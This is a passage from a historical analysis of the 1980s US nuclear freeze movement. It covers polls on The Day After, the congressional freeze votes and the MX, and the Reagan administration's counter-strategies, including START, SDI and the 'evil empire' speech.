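Opponents of the freeze, like its activists, expected *The Day After* to build support for the movement. William Rusher, publisher of the conservative National Review, predicted "ignorant public hysteria", and the preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal airtime. Psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone. The dispute publicized the film, and its audience exceeded even the highest forecast of 80 million.

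Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random national samples by telephone on the evening ABC broadcast *The Day After*, before the film began and after it ended. They also examined how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. Viewers' opinions of nuclear weapons and nuclear war did not change, and no new wave of activism followed. The one surprise was a small patriotic rally effect, which helped Reagan.

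Other polls gave much the same result. Overpeck cites one by George Washington University, possibly part of the same project, in which support for the freeze movement was the same before and after the broadcast. In another, for Time, more people backed Reagan's nuclear policies after the film, and fewer thought a nuclear war likely. Hotlines for distressed viewers were mostly quiet, though one operator near Washington said, "We anticipated a panic."

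Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reached a different conclusion. They surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more on respondents' minds, and they thought they were less likely to survive one and felt less able to do anything to prevent it. Yet more of them, especially among those who had watched, said they intended to take part in antinuclear activity. Many of the changes appeared in the whole sample, including people who had not seen the film, and the researchers attributed this to the publicity around it.

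The studies disagree less than they seem to, because Crossen and colleagues looked mainly for changes in what people thought the government should do, while Schofield and Pavelchak asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and how they felt about it. According to Overpeck, another study, by Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, found that the film had little effect on opinions about policy but made nuclear war a more important concern for many viewers.

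The designs also have opposite weaknesses. Crossen and colleagues did all their interviews in one evening, so no other news could affect the comparison. But the people they called before the film had already lived through weeks of publicity, so their answers already reflected any effect it had. Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier and could capture more of that effect, but this also left time for other frightening news to influence the results. Without a group that had missed the whole controversy, they could not separate the effect of the publicity from that of other news.

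Support had little room to grow, since 72% already favoured a freeze. The campaign needed those people to care more, and for a few weeks they did. But the film offered no remedy, and people felt they had less influence than before, which is close to the despair Forsberg had warned about in 1979. Volunteers at viewing parties could encourage people to work for the freeze, but most of the 100 million viewers watched without them.

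### The salience figures on one timeline

The table combines Gallup's published figures with one 1989 poll by another organisation. The categories differ between surveys, so small changes in the middle column mean little.

| Date | Named war or foreign affairs as the top problem | Named unemployment | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | – | – | Central Park rally |
| October 1982 | – | 61% | State ballots follow in November |
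| April 1983 | – | 54% | House passes its resolution in May |
| July 1983 | about 6% (nuclear war) | – | |
| October 1983 | – | 41% | Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September |
| December 1983 | 24% (nuclear war) | – | Euromissiles begin to arrive and *The Day After* airs in November |
| February 1984 | – | 29% | |
| January 1985 | – | 20% | Reagan begins his second term |
| June 1985 | 23% (war and international unrest) | 21% | |
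| October 1985 | 20% (international tensions) | 24%, with fear of recession | |
| January 1986 | 30% (international tensions), including 11% for nuclear war and the arms race | 18%, with fear of recession | |
| Early 1989 | 9% (international strains) | – | |

The rally, the ballots and the House vote all came before the peak, and none of them made nuclear war a leading concern for long, since the July 1983 figure was only 6%. These surveys could have missed a rise that lasted only a few weeks around the rally, but by October 1982 almost everyone was naming the economy.

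The recession was much of the reason more Americans didn't name nuclear war when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. Most people give one answer to that question, and someone who has just lost a job is unlikely to say "nuclear war". In the Los Angeles Times' 1989 article *Fear of Military Threats Plummets but Nation Worries About Japan*, Gallup's pollsters explained that concern about foreign affairs had fallen to very low levels only twice before, both times because economic distress pushed aside nearly everything else. The freeze movement was at its largest during such a period. As fewer people worried about jobs, more could put nuclear war first.

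The recovery was gradual, though, and cannot account for most of a fourfold rise in five months. The film can probably account for some of it. But in the same five months the Korean airliner was shot down with 269 people on board, and American missiles reached Europe while the two governments' talks on them were at a standstill. Gallup did not ask people why they had named nuclear war, so nobody can tell how much each event contributed to the rise. The Freeze Campaign's organisers were good at giving frightened people something to do, but the fear came from events the campaign did not cause.

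### What the reporters covered

News coverage seems to have peaked at the same time as public concern and then fallen faster. Wittner describes a "rapid falloff" in coverage after 1983, though he gives no yearly counts.

Even at the height of interest, much of the coverage was not about the freeze. Overpeck found that before *The Day After* the press concentrated on whether the film would traumatise its audience. Afterwards, many reports opened with distraught viewers even when they went on to quote just as many calm ones. ABC broadcast a discussion straight after the film. George Shultz, the secretary of state, spoke first, which The Bulwark says the White House and the network had arranged together. The panel consisted of three former senior officials, Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara and Brent Scowcroft, with the astronomer Carl Sagan, the conservative editor William F. Buckley and the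 writer Elie Wiesel. Most of the speakers were the kind of experts whose monopoly on explaining nuclear war the movement had set out to break. Sagan argued for smaller arsenals, but nobody from the Freeze Campaign was on the panel.

### Does the issue-attention cycle fit?

In Downs's account, the public becomes alarmed about a problem and eager to solve it, then realises how much a solution would cost, loses interest and turns to something else. The freeze roughly fits this pattern. Public attention rose sharply and news coverage soon fell, while the American and Soviet governments went on building weapons.

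The order of events fits Downs's cycle less well. The cycle begins with alarm, and there was certainly alarm in 1981. But organised enthusiasm was greatest in 1982, more than a year before the measured salience of nuclear war peaked.

Public concern also lasted longer than Downs's cycle would suggest. In January 1985, two months after Reagan's re-election, a survey of 1,017 adults found people worrying less about the economy and more about nuclear war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy*. That June, in a Gallup poll reported by the Los Angeles Times (1985), war and international unrest narrowly overtook unemployment as the problem people named most. By January 1986, many of the foreign worries were about terrorism and the Middle East, and only 11% of respondents named nuclear war or the arms race, according to the Los Angeles Times column *The Nation* (1986).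 If the categories are comparable, that was less than half the December 1983 figure but still nearly twice the figure for July 1983, even though the movement had faded since then and the freeze had just won its House vote, its greatest success in Congress, when the July poll was taken.

Boredom is therefore a poor explanation for what happened between 1984 and 1986. In *How to Save the World*, the political scientist David Meyer objects to Downs's cycle on similar grounds. He argues that mass concern falls when governments appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it. The long decline to 9% by 1989 is consistent with this, because by then Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had signed a treaty to remove the Euromissiles and their Soviet counterparts. Meyer's argument explains less about 1984, when there were no arms talks and reporters were already losing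 interest.

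## What did Congress vote for in 1982 and 1983?

Members of both chambers introduced the first freeze resolutions on 10 March 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982). Kennedy and Hatfield led in the Senate, and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, led in the House. Their resolutions proposed an immediate freeze and stayed close to Forsberg's wording in the Call. Over the next twenty months, the House first replaced their proposal with Reagan's, then passed a freeze resolution with so many amendments that both sides claimed to have won. The Senate set the freeze aside.

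### Two resolutions for a freeze

Senators Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, soon offered a rival to Kennedy and Hatfield's proposal, a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels". Reagan endorsed their version on the day he rejected an immediate freeze. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982), analysts at the Congressional Research Service, traced the difference to the two camps' views of the military balance. Kennedy's supporters thought the superpowers were roughly level and could freeze their arsenals at once. Jackson's supporters thought the Soviet Union was ahead in key areas and wanted cuts to correct the imbalance before a freeze.

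Lowenthal and Freedman observed that after Reagan's endorsement the argument was less about whether to freeze than about the order of events. The order determined whether anything would stop, because under the Jackson-Warner plan both countries could keep building until negotiators had agreed on cuts, and the administration itself expected its START talks to take as long as ten years. A member of Congress could now vote for "a freeze" that might halt nothing until the 1990s, which makes this an early case of co-optation.

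In June the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 12 to 5 for a text that supported Reagan's START proposal and did not mention a freeze. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982) called this a victory for the president. Two weeks later the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a proposal by its chairman, the Wisconsin Democrat Clement Zablocki, that START should lead to a "mutual, verifiable freeze on the testing, production and further deployment" of nuclear weapons, followed by "substantial, equitable and verifiable reductions". Zablocki also wanted the United States to approve SALT II. Lowenthal and Freedman give the committee's vote as 28 to 8, while The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* gives it as 26 to 9, with seven Republicans in favour.

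The full House took up Zablocki's text on 5 August 1982. William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered a substitute that called for reductions to equal levels before a freeze. It won by 204 to 202, so one switched vote would have defeated it. Freeze supporters then lost a motion to send the resolution back to committee, by 175 to 229, and the House passed Broomfield's version by 273 to 125.

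President Reagan congratulated the House and said the vote gave "strong support for our negotiators" (Reagan Library, 1982). The Soviet news agency TASS accused his administration of winning the vote by "blackmail".

### The debate of spring 1983

Democrats gained 26 House seats on the day in November 1982 that eight states approved a freeze. Zablocki tried again with House Joint Resolution 13, which his committee approved in March 1983 by 27 to 9. Four Republicans and all but one of the Democrats voted yes. Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended* warned that a victory on the floor would be "somewhat deceptive", because the text had changed since it lost in 1982. Among other changes, the version that eventually passed asked negotiators to preserve existing limits on nuclear weapons and no longer called for approval of SALT II.

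Republicans expected to lose, so they fought over the wording and the timetable. In March the House voted 215 to 209 against exempting Reagan's weapons programme from the freeze and 226 to 195 against making the freeze only an option for negotiators, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. More amendments followed, and the leadership put off the final vote.

On 21 April the House voted 214 to 194 to shorten the debate, which eliminated about 40 pending amendments to a central part of the resolution. Speaker Thomas "Tip" O'Neill predicted that the freeze would win by 50 to 100 votes, according to the Oregon Daily Emerald's *Nuclear freeze nears a final vote in House* (1983). Members debated the resolution for a total of 42 hours on six days.

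The most important amendment came just before the final vote. Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, proposed that the reductions following a freeze be achieved "within a reasonable, specified period of time", which the negotiators would set. Both camps agreed that the freeze would lapse if the two countries missed the deadline, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The amendment passed by 221 to 203, and opponents of the resolution, who had delayed it for nearly two months, agreed to a final vote.

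The amendment addressed the objection that a freeze gave neither government a reason to make cuts. With a deadline, each side would know that the other could start building again. But a government that disliked the freeze could easily escape it by stalling the talks on reductions until the halt expired.

On 4 May 1983 the House passed the resolution by 278 to 149. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, summarizes the final text in *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983). The table compares the resolution's main provisions with what the movement had asked for.

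| Subject | Text the House passed | Compared with the movement's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | An "immediate, mutual and verifiable" freeze, then reductions | The same |
| Length of the freeze | Lapses if reductions do not follow in the time negotiators set | Weaker: the Call had no deadline |
| Timing and method | Negotiators decide "when and how" to achieve it | Less definite |
| American weapons before a treaty | Modernisation and deployment may continue | Compatible with a mutual freeze, but no help against new weapons in the meantime |
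| Euromissiles | The United States may carry out NATO's 1979 decision until there is an agreement | As above |
| Replacement | One for one, with the same type | The same |
| Submarines | Excluded from the ban on delivery systems | Close: Forsberg allowed replacements |
| Build-down | Congressional committees to study it | A rival proposal |

Several of these provisions did not weaken Forsberg's proposal, which was already mutual and allowed like-for-like replacement. But organisers had hoped to use a freeze vote to argue against the MX and other new weapons, and the House had now said in advance that its vote was not an argument against them.

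Robert Michel, the Republican leader, told the House, "Make no mistake about it, the pure 'freeze' has lost." O'Neill called the vote unique in the history of arms control. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reported that both sides had claimed victory. Reagan welcomed the Levitas amendment in a statement (Reagan Library, 1983), but in NZPA's *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan* he said he could not "responsibly support" even the "greatly improved" resolution.

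Support for the freeze grew less between 1982 and 1983 than the 129-vote margin suggests. In August 1982, 202 members voted against Broomfield's substitute, and in May 1983, 203 voted against Levitas's amendment. On the three other close votes that spring, the freeze side had between 214 and 226 votes. About 200 to 225 members would therefore defend the freeze when it was under attack, and the new Democrats had increased that number only modestly. The rest of the 278 voted for the resolution once it was safe to support. Even if everyone who missed the Levitas vote later backed the resolution, at least 64 members must have voted for both his deadline and the final resolution.

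### What the resolution could and could not do

Members spent much of the 42 hours debating whether the resolution would bind the president. The confusion arose because a joint resolution, like a bill, goes to the president to sign or veto once both chambers pass it, and becomes law if he signs. But Zablocki's text set goals for American negotiators without penalising them for pursuing others, and it left the president's power to make treaties unchanged.

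Republicans took advantage of this. If the resolution was binding, they could say Congress was trying to run the Geneva talks, and if it wasn't, they could ask why the House was spending weeks on it. Henry Hyde of Illinois, who led the opposition, told Zablocki he was standing on two stools that were moving apart, one marked binding and the other not. Michel said that trying to embrace the resolution was like trying to embrace "50 pounds of jello", according to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*. Paul Simon, an Illinois Democrat who supported the resolution, was impatient to finish. "It is basically a message to the president," he said.

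Simon was right about the resolution's legal effect. It could not stop weapons tests, halt production or withhold funding. The administration had asked for $23.1 billion for strategic forces in the 1983 budget year, and Lowenthal and Freedman estimated that a freeze would have affected at least $14.47 billion of it. Congress had to vote on the weapons themselves to cut that money.

The administration evidently thought that even a message from Congress might affect the negotiations. Its officials argued that freeze resolutions would show Moscow what Congress was likely to accept, and would encourage Soviet leaders to bypass the negotiators and appeal directly to Congress and the American public. The United States had no way to put similar pressure on the Soviet government. Even a resolution friendly to the president could raise this kind of worry. In September 1982 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee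 called the Foreign Relations Committee's text, which praised START, "an unconstitutional exercise of congressional power".

### Twenty days later, the MX

On 24 May 1983 the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for developing and flight-testing the MX. A freeze would have banned the missile, and its accuracy made it the kind of weapon that most worried freeze supporters.

At least 82 members who voted for the freeze, nearly three in ten of its supporters, voted within three weeks to fund the MX, a missile the freeze was meant to stop. The MX received 239 votes. Only 149 members had opposed the freeze and eight had not voted, so even if all 157 supported the missile, the other 82 votes had to come from members who had voted for the freeze.

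Members who voted for both the freeze and the MX could defend both votes. The freeze was to be mutual, the Soviet Union had not agreed to one, and the text of 4 May allowed modernisation until it did. Some members may also have believed Reagan's argument that the MX would give Moscow a reason to bargain. But the freeze movement had set out to end the habit of justifying each new weapon as something to trade away and then keeping it. Its supporters pointed to missiles with several independently targeted warheads, which American negotiators had once kept as a bargaining chip and which Henry Kissinger later regretted.

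### Build-down and the Senate

Many moderates wanted something between the freeze and Reagan's programme, and they supported "build-down", a proposal that let a country deploy new warheads only if it retired a larger number of old ones. William Cohen, a Republican senator from Maine, was its leading advocate.

If the ratio were two for one, deploying 100 MX missiles with ten warheads each would require the United States to retire 2,000 older warheads, shrinking its arsenal by 1,000. Military planners could choose the new weapons, but they would have to give up older warheads for each one. Edmund Muskie, a former secretary of state who had supported the freeze, wrote in the Washington Post that planners would have to "decide whether modernization was worth the price".

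Build-down was attractive because it allowed both countries to replace weapons that made a crisis more dangerous. A missile with several warheads in a fixed silo is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy them all with one or two warheads. David Durenberger, a Minnesota Republican, argued that replacing such missiles with single-warhead ones would make both sides safer, and that a literal freeze would probably forbid it. He also worried about the B-52 bombers, the last of which was built more than 20 years earlier. He considered bombers the least threatening part of the arsenal because they take hours to reach their targets and can be recalled.

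Freeze supporters replied that build-down would let the arms race continue where it was most dangerous. In the example above, the United States would have fewer warheads but a greater ability to destroy Soviet silos, and the Soviet Union could modernise in the same way. They also doubted that negotiators could agree on build-down any faster than on START. These are good objections to simply counting warheads. They are weaker against Durenberger's single-warhead missile, because the freeze did not distinguish stabilising replacements from dangerous ones.

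The Senate debated both ideas on the evening of 31 October 1983. Kennedy offered the freeze as an amendment to a bill to raise the federal borrowing limit, which was due to expire at midnight. Robert Dole, the Republican managing the bill, dismissed it as "the prime-time amendment we expected for the nightly news". Kennedy answered that a freeze was relevant to the debt because it would save $100 billion over five years.

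The arguments in the Congressional Record (1983) had changed little since the movement began. Jesse Helms of North Carolina listed seven earlier "freezes" that he said the Soviets had ignored or violated. By his own description, five of them were unilateral steps, such as Carter's cancellation of the B-1 bomber, whereas the Freeze Campaign was asking for a joint agreement. Helms had a stronger argument about the age of the weapons. By his figures, 77% of American warheads were on launchers at least 15 years old, while 70% of Soviet warheads were on launchers less than five years old. Freeze supporters cited a panel that Reagan had appointed under Brent Scowcroft, which had found that American forces could still reliably deter an attack.

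Cohen read out a New York Times editorial that praised a dozen or more pro-freeze senators for endorsing build-down and criticised freeze enthusiasts for attacking it. Its writers complained that "stop, now" still had "no next sentence".

The Senate then voted to table Kennedy's amendment, reportedly by 58 to 40. Tabling kills an amendment without a direct vote on its merits, which suited senators who disliked the freeze but didn't want to be recorded against it. About 34 senators had been backing a freeze resolution that March, so Kennedy had gained a little ground. But a Republican Senate was never likely to pass the amendment, and even if it had passed, Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed it.

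### A cheap vote or a useful one?

Voting for the May 1983 resolution carried almost no political risk for a member whose constituents had just voted for a freeze. The resolution cancelled no weapons and closed no factories, and it had little chance in the Senate. Few voters were likely to punish a later vote for the MX, because nuclear war was still a low priority for most of the public that summer. The 64 or more members who supported both the deadline and the final resolution could point to a vote that each side favored.

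Yet opponents spent 42 hours fighting the resolution, so they probably did not think it was worthless. Mackay wondered at the time why the Democrats had pushed so hard for a resolution with no force and why the Republicans had resisted it so fiercely. The most likely explanation is that both parties were thinking about later votes, when a clear House majority for a freeze might have made the next missile harder to fund.

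The best evidence that the freeze gave Congress some bargaining power comes from Senator Durenberger, who voted against it but had "no doubt" that the freeze campaign had been "the major force" behind the administration's recent shift to more flexible positions in START. Cohen, another opponent, also thought that its advocates had done something constructive by focusing attention on nuclear weapons. Opponents had no obvious reason to exaggerate the movement's power, although a senator about to disappoint many of his constituents might well be generous to them. Durenberger was also crediting the campaign as a whole, which had pressured the administration well before the House passed anything. Reagan announced his START proposal in May 1982, before any committee had voted on a freeze.

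The case for influence over weapons budgets is much weaker. Congress's power over the MX missile came from its control of funding. In March 1982 the Senate Armed Services Committee refused to fund production until the administration decided how to base the missile, an objection unrelated to a freeze. In May 1983 the House had a similar chance to withhold money but gave it up, with the help of at least 82 members who had voted for the freeze.

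Reagan's clearest concession to Congress on the arms talks in 1983 was to add build-down to his negotiating position. He made this concession to the senators who had offered an alternative to the freeze.

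## How did the Reagan administration respond?

Reagan's aides began planning against the freeze in the spring of 1982, a year before the House passed its resolution. They wanted to protect his plan to raise military spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion by 1986 while cutting social programmes, and the freeze gave opponents of those priorities a cause to support.

Reagan at first made two arguments against the freeze. On 16 March he told Oklahoma's legislators that it did not go far enough, and on 31 March he warned that it would lock in a Soviet lead. Neither argument caught on, according to *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011), which draws on White House files. But many people were still open to persuasion. In an NBC News/Associated Press poll that April, 56% of respondents had not formed an opinion of Reagan's own disarmament policies.

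### What his aides advised

On 16 April Red Cavaney, of the White House office that dealt with outside groups, wrote to the deputy chief of staff, Michael Deaver, that he expected the freeze to crowd out almost every public issue except jobs. He doubted that anyone could neutralise the movement, and he advised against deriding its supporters because their beliefs might be moral ones. He thought Reagan should come across as "an honest man wrestling with a very real dilemma".

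Six days later William Clark, the national security adviser, sent a memo to Reagan's three closest aides. He wanted the administration to take the offensive before the November elections and present Reagan as a peacemaker without letting "the Russians off the hook". He also warned against picking a fight with people like the evangelist Billy Graham, the Catholic bishops or the mayor of Pella, Iowa. Clark wanted officials to meet their critics publicly. Maar reports that White House staff were also privately collecting information on the freeze and following Ground Zero Week, which Clark wanted to keep from the activists. He thought the issue might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge".

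James Cicconi, an assistant to chief of staff James Baker, argued more bluntly that unless the administration adopted "freeze language" it would not succeed in "co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement". A later critic also called the plan co-optation.

These memos are good evidence of what officials wanted, but weaker evidence of why Reagan gave any particular speech. Baker put David Gergen, the communications director, and Robert McFarlane, Clark's deputy, in charge of a joint effort. They had a working group by late May, but Peterson judges that they failed to carry out Clark's plan before the midterms.

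### "I'm with you"

On 17 April, the day before Ground Zero Week began, Reagan said in a radio address from Camp David that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you" (Reagan Library, 1982). He added that a freeze would be fine if the United States and the Soviet Union were equal in strategic strength, but that they were not. The address came a day after Cavaney's memo and five days before Clark's, so Clark's plan formalized what Reagan had already begun to do.

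The administration's loose talk about surviving a nuclear war had done much to draw people to the movement. Once Reagan agreed that nobody could win such a war, he and the protesters disagreed mainly about the military balance. That disagreement favored him because most people could not check the figures, and support for a freeze fell sharply when pollsters asked people to assume a Soviet advantage.

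### START, or cuts in place of a freeze

Three weeks later, on 9 May, Reagan made a counter-offer. He used the fiftieth anniversary of his graduation from Eureka College in Illinois to "launch our START program", as he wrote in his diary (Reagan, 1982, *Diary Entry*). He had been meeting his National Security Council to settle the American position since 21 April, in the middle of Ground Zero Week, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

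At a news conference on 13 May 1982, Reagan said each side had about 7,500 warheads on missiles that could arrive within minutes, and proposed cutting them by a third, to about 5,000 (text at the Reagan Library). The first phase would also limit each country to 850 long-range missiles on land and at sea, with no more than 2,500 warheads on the land-based ones, according to *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982).

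The limits were equal, but they would have required larger cuts from the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation counted 1,572 American and 2,387 Soviet land and submarine missile launchers that year. To reach 850, the United States would have had to give up 722 (46%) and the Soviet Union 1,537 (64%). The separate limit on land-based warheads would also have hurt the Soviet Union more, because its strength was in land-based missiles. The 850 limit did not apply to bombers, in which the United States was stronger by the freeze supporters' count.

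Time said the START proposal favoured the United States so heavily that people would question the administration's sincerity. The journalist Strobe Talbott suggested renaming it "STALL".

Even so, START was awkward for the movement. Forsberg had presented the freeze as the bold but practical first step. Now Reagan could say that he wanted to remove thousands of warheads while the movement wanted to leave them in place. The movement replied that a freeze would stop new weapons while negotiators argued about the old ones. This argument was sound but took longer to explain.

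Reagan had already tried this approach in Europe. In late 1981 he had proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel the Euromissiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s. According to Peterson, Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the idea, expected the Soviets to refuse and so lose a propaganda battle. In July 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart sketched a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but the White House rejected it. Reagan liked the zero option partly because it was easy to explain to the public. He also seems to have believed in deep cuts, so he may well have been sincere in offering proposals that some of his officials designed to fail.

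### The claim that Soviet agents were behind the movement

Reagan questioned the European movement's independence before the American one was well known. In a December 1981 interview, preserved in the Reagan Library's *Active Measures and Nuclear Freeze* (1982), he said an organisation "bought and paid for" by the Soviet Union had sponsored that autumn's marches. On 4 October 1982, in remarks shown on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, he made a similar charge about the freeze. When a reporter asked him for evidence on 11 November, he replied that there was "no question about foreign agents" sent to help "instigate" the movement and keep it going. He mentioned the New York rally in particular.

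The White House then produced a list of published articles. The Associated Press traced Reagan's claim largely to allegations about Europe and to an article in Reader's Digest, according to The Michigan Daily's *Reader's Digest source of Reagan claim* (1982). Forsberg replied in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* that Reagan had said only that the Soviets had tried to infiltrate the campaign, not that they had succeeded. In December Reagan went further and said that Brezhnev had first proposed a freeze, in February 1981. By that February, Forsberg's Call was ten months old and three Massachusetts districts had already voted for a freeze.

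The FBI did have evidence of Soviet interest. In January 1983 Clark sent Reagan extracts from testimony that Edward O'Malley, the bureau's assistant director for intelligence, had given to the House intelligence committee in July 1982 (Reagan Library, *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*, 1982). O'Malley said that members of the American Communist Party led the US Peace Council, the American branch of a Soviet front organisation, and that the KGB secretly passed money to the party. KGB officers, he said, had told their contacts to watch the coalitions forming within the peace movement, attend its meetings and help plan demonstrations. He said party members had helped plan the rally of 12 June 1982, but he would not attribute its turnout, which he put at 500,000, to them.

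Kenneth deGraffenreid, the aide who prepared the extracts, told Clark that the committee's report supported the president's statement, though it supported only part of what the president had said. Soviet agents had tried to influence the movement and their American allies had joined in, but O'Malley gave no sign that they had started it or kept it going, which left the turnout unexplained. Peterson notes that an FBI report released in March 1983 concluded that the Soviet government did not "directly control or manipulate" the movement.

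Peterson thinks the accusation raised doubts because the movement had no single leader to answer it. But there is little sign of this in the polls, where average support for a freeze was the same in 1983 as in 1982. The accusation may still have hurt the campaign, since organisers spent time defending their loyalty instead of talking about weapons.

### Friendly to the followers, hostile to the organisers

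In the same November answer, Reagan said that the "overwhelming majority" of people in the movement were sincere, and that "they're saying the same thing I'm saying", because he too wanted fewer nuclear weapons. He was attacking the organisers while trying to win over their followers. Only praising the movement would have strengthened it, while only attacking it would have insulted the roughly seven in ten Americans who favoured a freeze. By doing both, he gave worried supporters a reason to leave the campaign and offered them START as an alternative.

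Clark's memo suggests that this was partly deliberate. But Reagan's advisers also disagreed with each other. Cavaney wanted respect for freeze supporters, while John Kwapisz, a lawyer who wrote to the White House that April, wanted a media campaign against what he called the "anti-defense movement" and its Vietnam-era organisers. Peterson sees Reagan as wavering between the two positions. The combination may have resulted as much from this disagreement and wavering as from any plan.

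The administration treated the Catholic bishops in much the same way. Officials remained cordial and claimed to disagree with nothing in the bishops' pastoral letter on nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, an unsigned memo of December 1982 proposed using Reagan's opposition to abortion to divide the bishops and win back Catholic voters, whom the Republicans had been losing. Reagan's ambassador at large, Vernon Walters, also visited the Vatican. Two conservative columnists reported that he went to stop the bishops' "nuclear heresy", but the purpose of his trip is still disputed.

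Reagan had less success arguing directly about the military balance. On 22 November 1982, he showed charts of military spending on television and said that "while the Soviet Union has raced, we have not", according to the Reagan Library text. Eight states had approved a freeze three weeks earlier.

### The "evil empire" speech

Evangelical Christians favoured a freeze by about three to one, like other Americans, though Cavaney had assumed they would be almost unanimously on the president's side. On 8 March 1983 Reagan addressed the National Association of Evangelicals in Orlando, Florida.

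In his *Remarks at the Annual Convention of the National Association of Evangelicals* (1983), available in full from the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, Reagan first discussed birth control for teenagers, school prayer and abortion, on which most of his audience agreed with him. He then called a freeze "a very dangerous fraud" and "merely the illusion of peace". He repeated the familiar objections about Soviet strength, bargaining and verification, and added a religious one, that to blame both countries equally was to give in to the "temptation of pride" and ignore "the aggressive impulses of an evil empire". According to Time, he had made parts of the speech tougher by hand.

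People could support a mutual freeze without deciding which government was worse. Reagan was telling churchgoers that this neutrality was itself a moral failure.

Accounts differ on how carefully Reagan planned the speech. According to the Office of the Historian, Secretary of State George Shultz later wrote that nobody had developed the phrase "evil empire" through any systematic process. Zakheim argues in *Winning the Cold War*, an essay sympathetic to Reagan, that the president chose the audience and date with care, with a vote on the MX missile due in May. They could both be right, since Shultz was writing about the words and Zakheim about the occasion. Reagan's diary entry that night mentions three standing ovations and "our need for a strong defense", but not the phrase or the freeze.

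The evangelicals' convention took no side on the freeze despite Reagan's appeal, and heard two theologians present opposing views the day after his speech, according to Christianity Today's *Reagan Courts Evangelical Clout against Nuclear Freeze*. The poll showing three-to-one support appeared in the Washington Post that July, four months after the speech.

### The missile shield

On 23 March, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the research programme that became SDI. He hoped for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". About 80% of the speech, however, was an argument for rearmament, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004).

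SDI was a better answer to the movement than START had been. Physicians and Ground Zero organisers had spent two years teaching people that their cities had no defence and that only stopping the weapons could make them safe. Reagan accepted their description of the danger but promised a shield instead. The shield required no Soviet agreement, which suited a public that wanted a freeze but expected Moscow to cheat, and nobody could test the promise for years.

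Some of Reagan's allies had hoped for this effect. In July 1982 the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, wrote to him that missile defence would be "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze advocates. Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation predicted that a satellite-based system would "undercut the freeze crusade". These statements show what supporters expected of missile defence, but not why Reagan chose it. His own dislike of nuclear weapons would have been reason enough, and his decision surprised even Shultz.

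Maar suggests that SDI may have been a blow the campaign could not recover from. That seems too strong for 1983, because the House passed the freeze resolution six weeks after Reagan's SDI speech, and support for the freeze barely changed in the polls. SDI probably mattered more because it let people oppose the arms race while supporting Reagan.

### The Day After and the speech of January 1984

When ABC prepared to show *The Day After*, the administration again tried to use the public's fear to build support for its own policies. Its staff listed 26 possible responses, none of which disputed the horrors in the film. Gergen wanted the public to ask how to prevent a nuclear holocaust and to see Reagan's policies of deterrence and arms reduction as the only answer. The White House placed six opinion articles in newspapers, and Citizens for America, a conservative lobby group, held 110 press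 conferences the morning after the broadcast.

Reagan had seen the film in advance. He wrote in his diary that it was "powerfully done" and left him "greatly depressed". He wanted Shultz, who was to appear after the broadcast, to say that the film showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

On 16 January 1984, Reagan gave a speech on relations with the Soviet Union in which he talked of compromise. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sharing a room with an American couple, Jim and Sally, with no language barrier. He asked whether they would debate their governments or compare notes about their children and their work. According to Maar, one of Reagan's own staff responded, "Who wrote this shit?"

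The speech did not offer a freeze, but it weakened a different part of the movement's appeal. Many people had joined because Reagan frightened them, and he was now talking about the Soviet people much as the marchers did.

### Why did Reagan change his tone?

Historians often call this the "Reagan reversal", but the change was less sudden than the name suggests. Reagan had said in April 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, and he ended his appeal against the freeze in Orlando by hoping for the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons. In July 1983 he opened his *Radio Address to the Nation on Arms Control and Reduction* (Reagan, 1983) with John F. Kennedy's words on peace from 1963. In an October address with the same title, he told listeners that "no issue concerns me more" than arms reduction. By January 1984, the biggest change was in how he spoke about the Soviet Union.

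One explanation is the coming election. Peterson argues that Reagan's aides treated the freeze mainly as a threat to his re-election, and records from 1982 support this. Clark was planning for the midterms, and Elizabeth Dole, who ran the public liaison office, wrote to Baker about the issue's "domestic political implications". By January 1983 Reagan's approval rating had fallen to 35%, and by 1984 polls showed wide support for negotiation. But neither Peterson nor Maar quotes a comparable memo about the January 1984 speech. Electoral calculation also does not explain why Reagan called for eliminating all nuclear weapons in his January 1985 inaugural address, when he could not run for president again.

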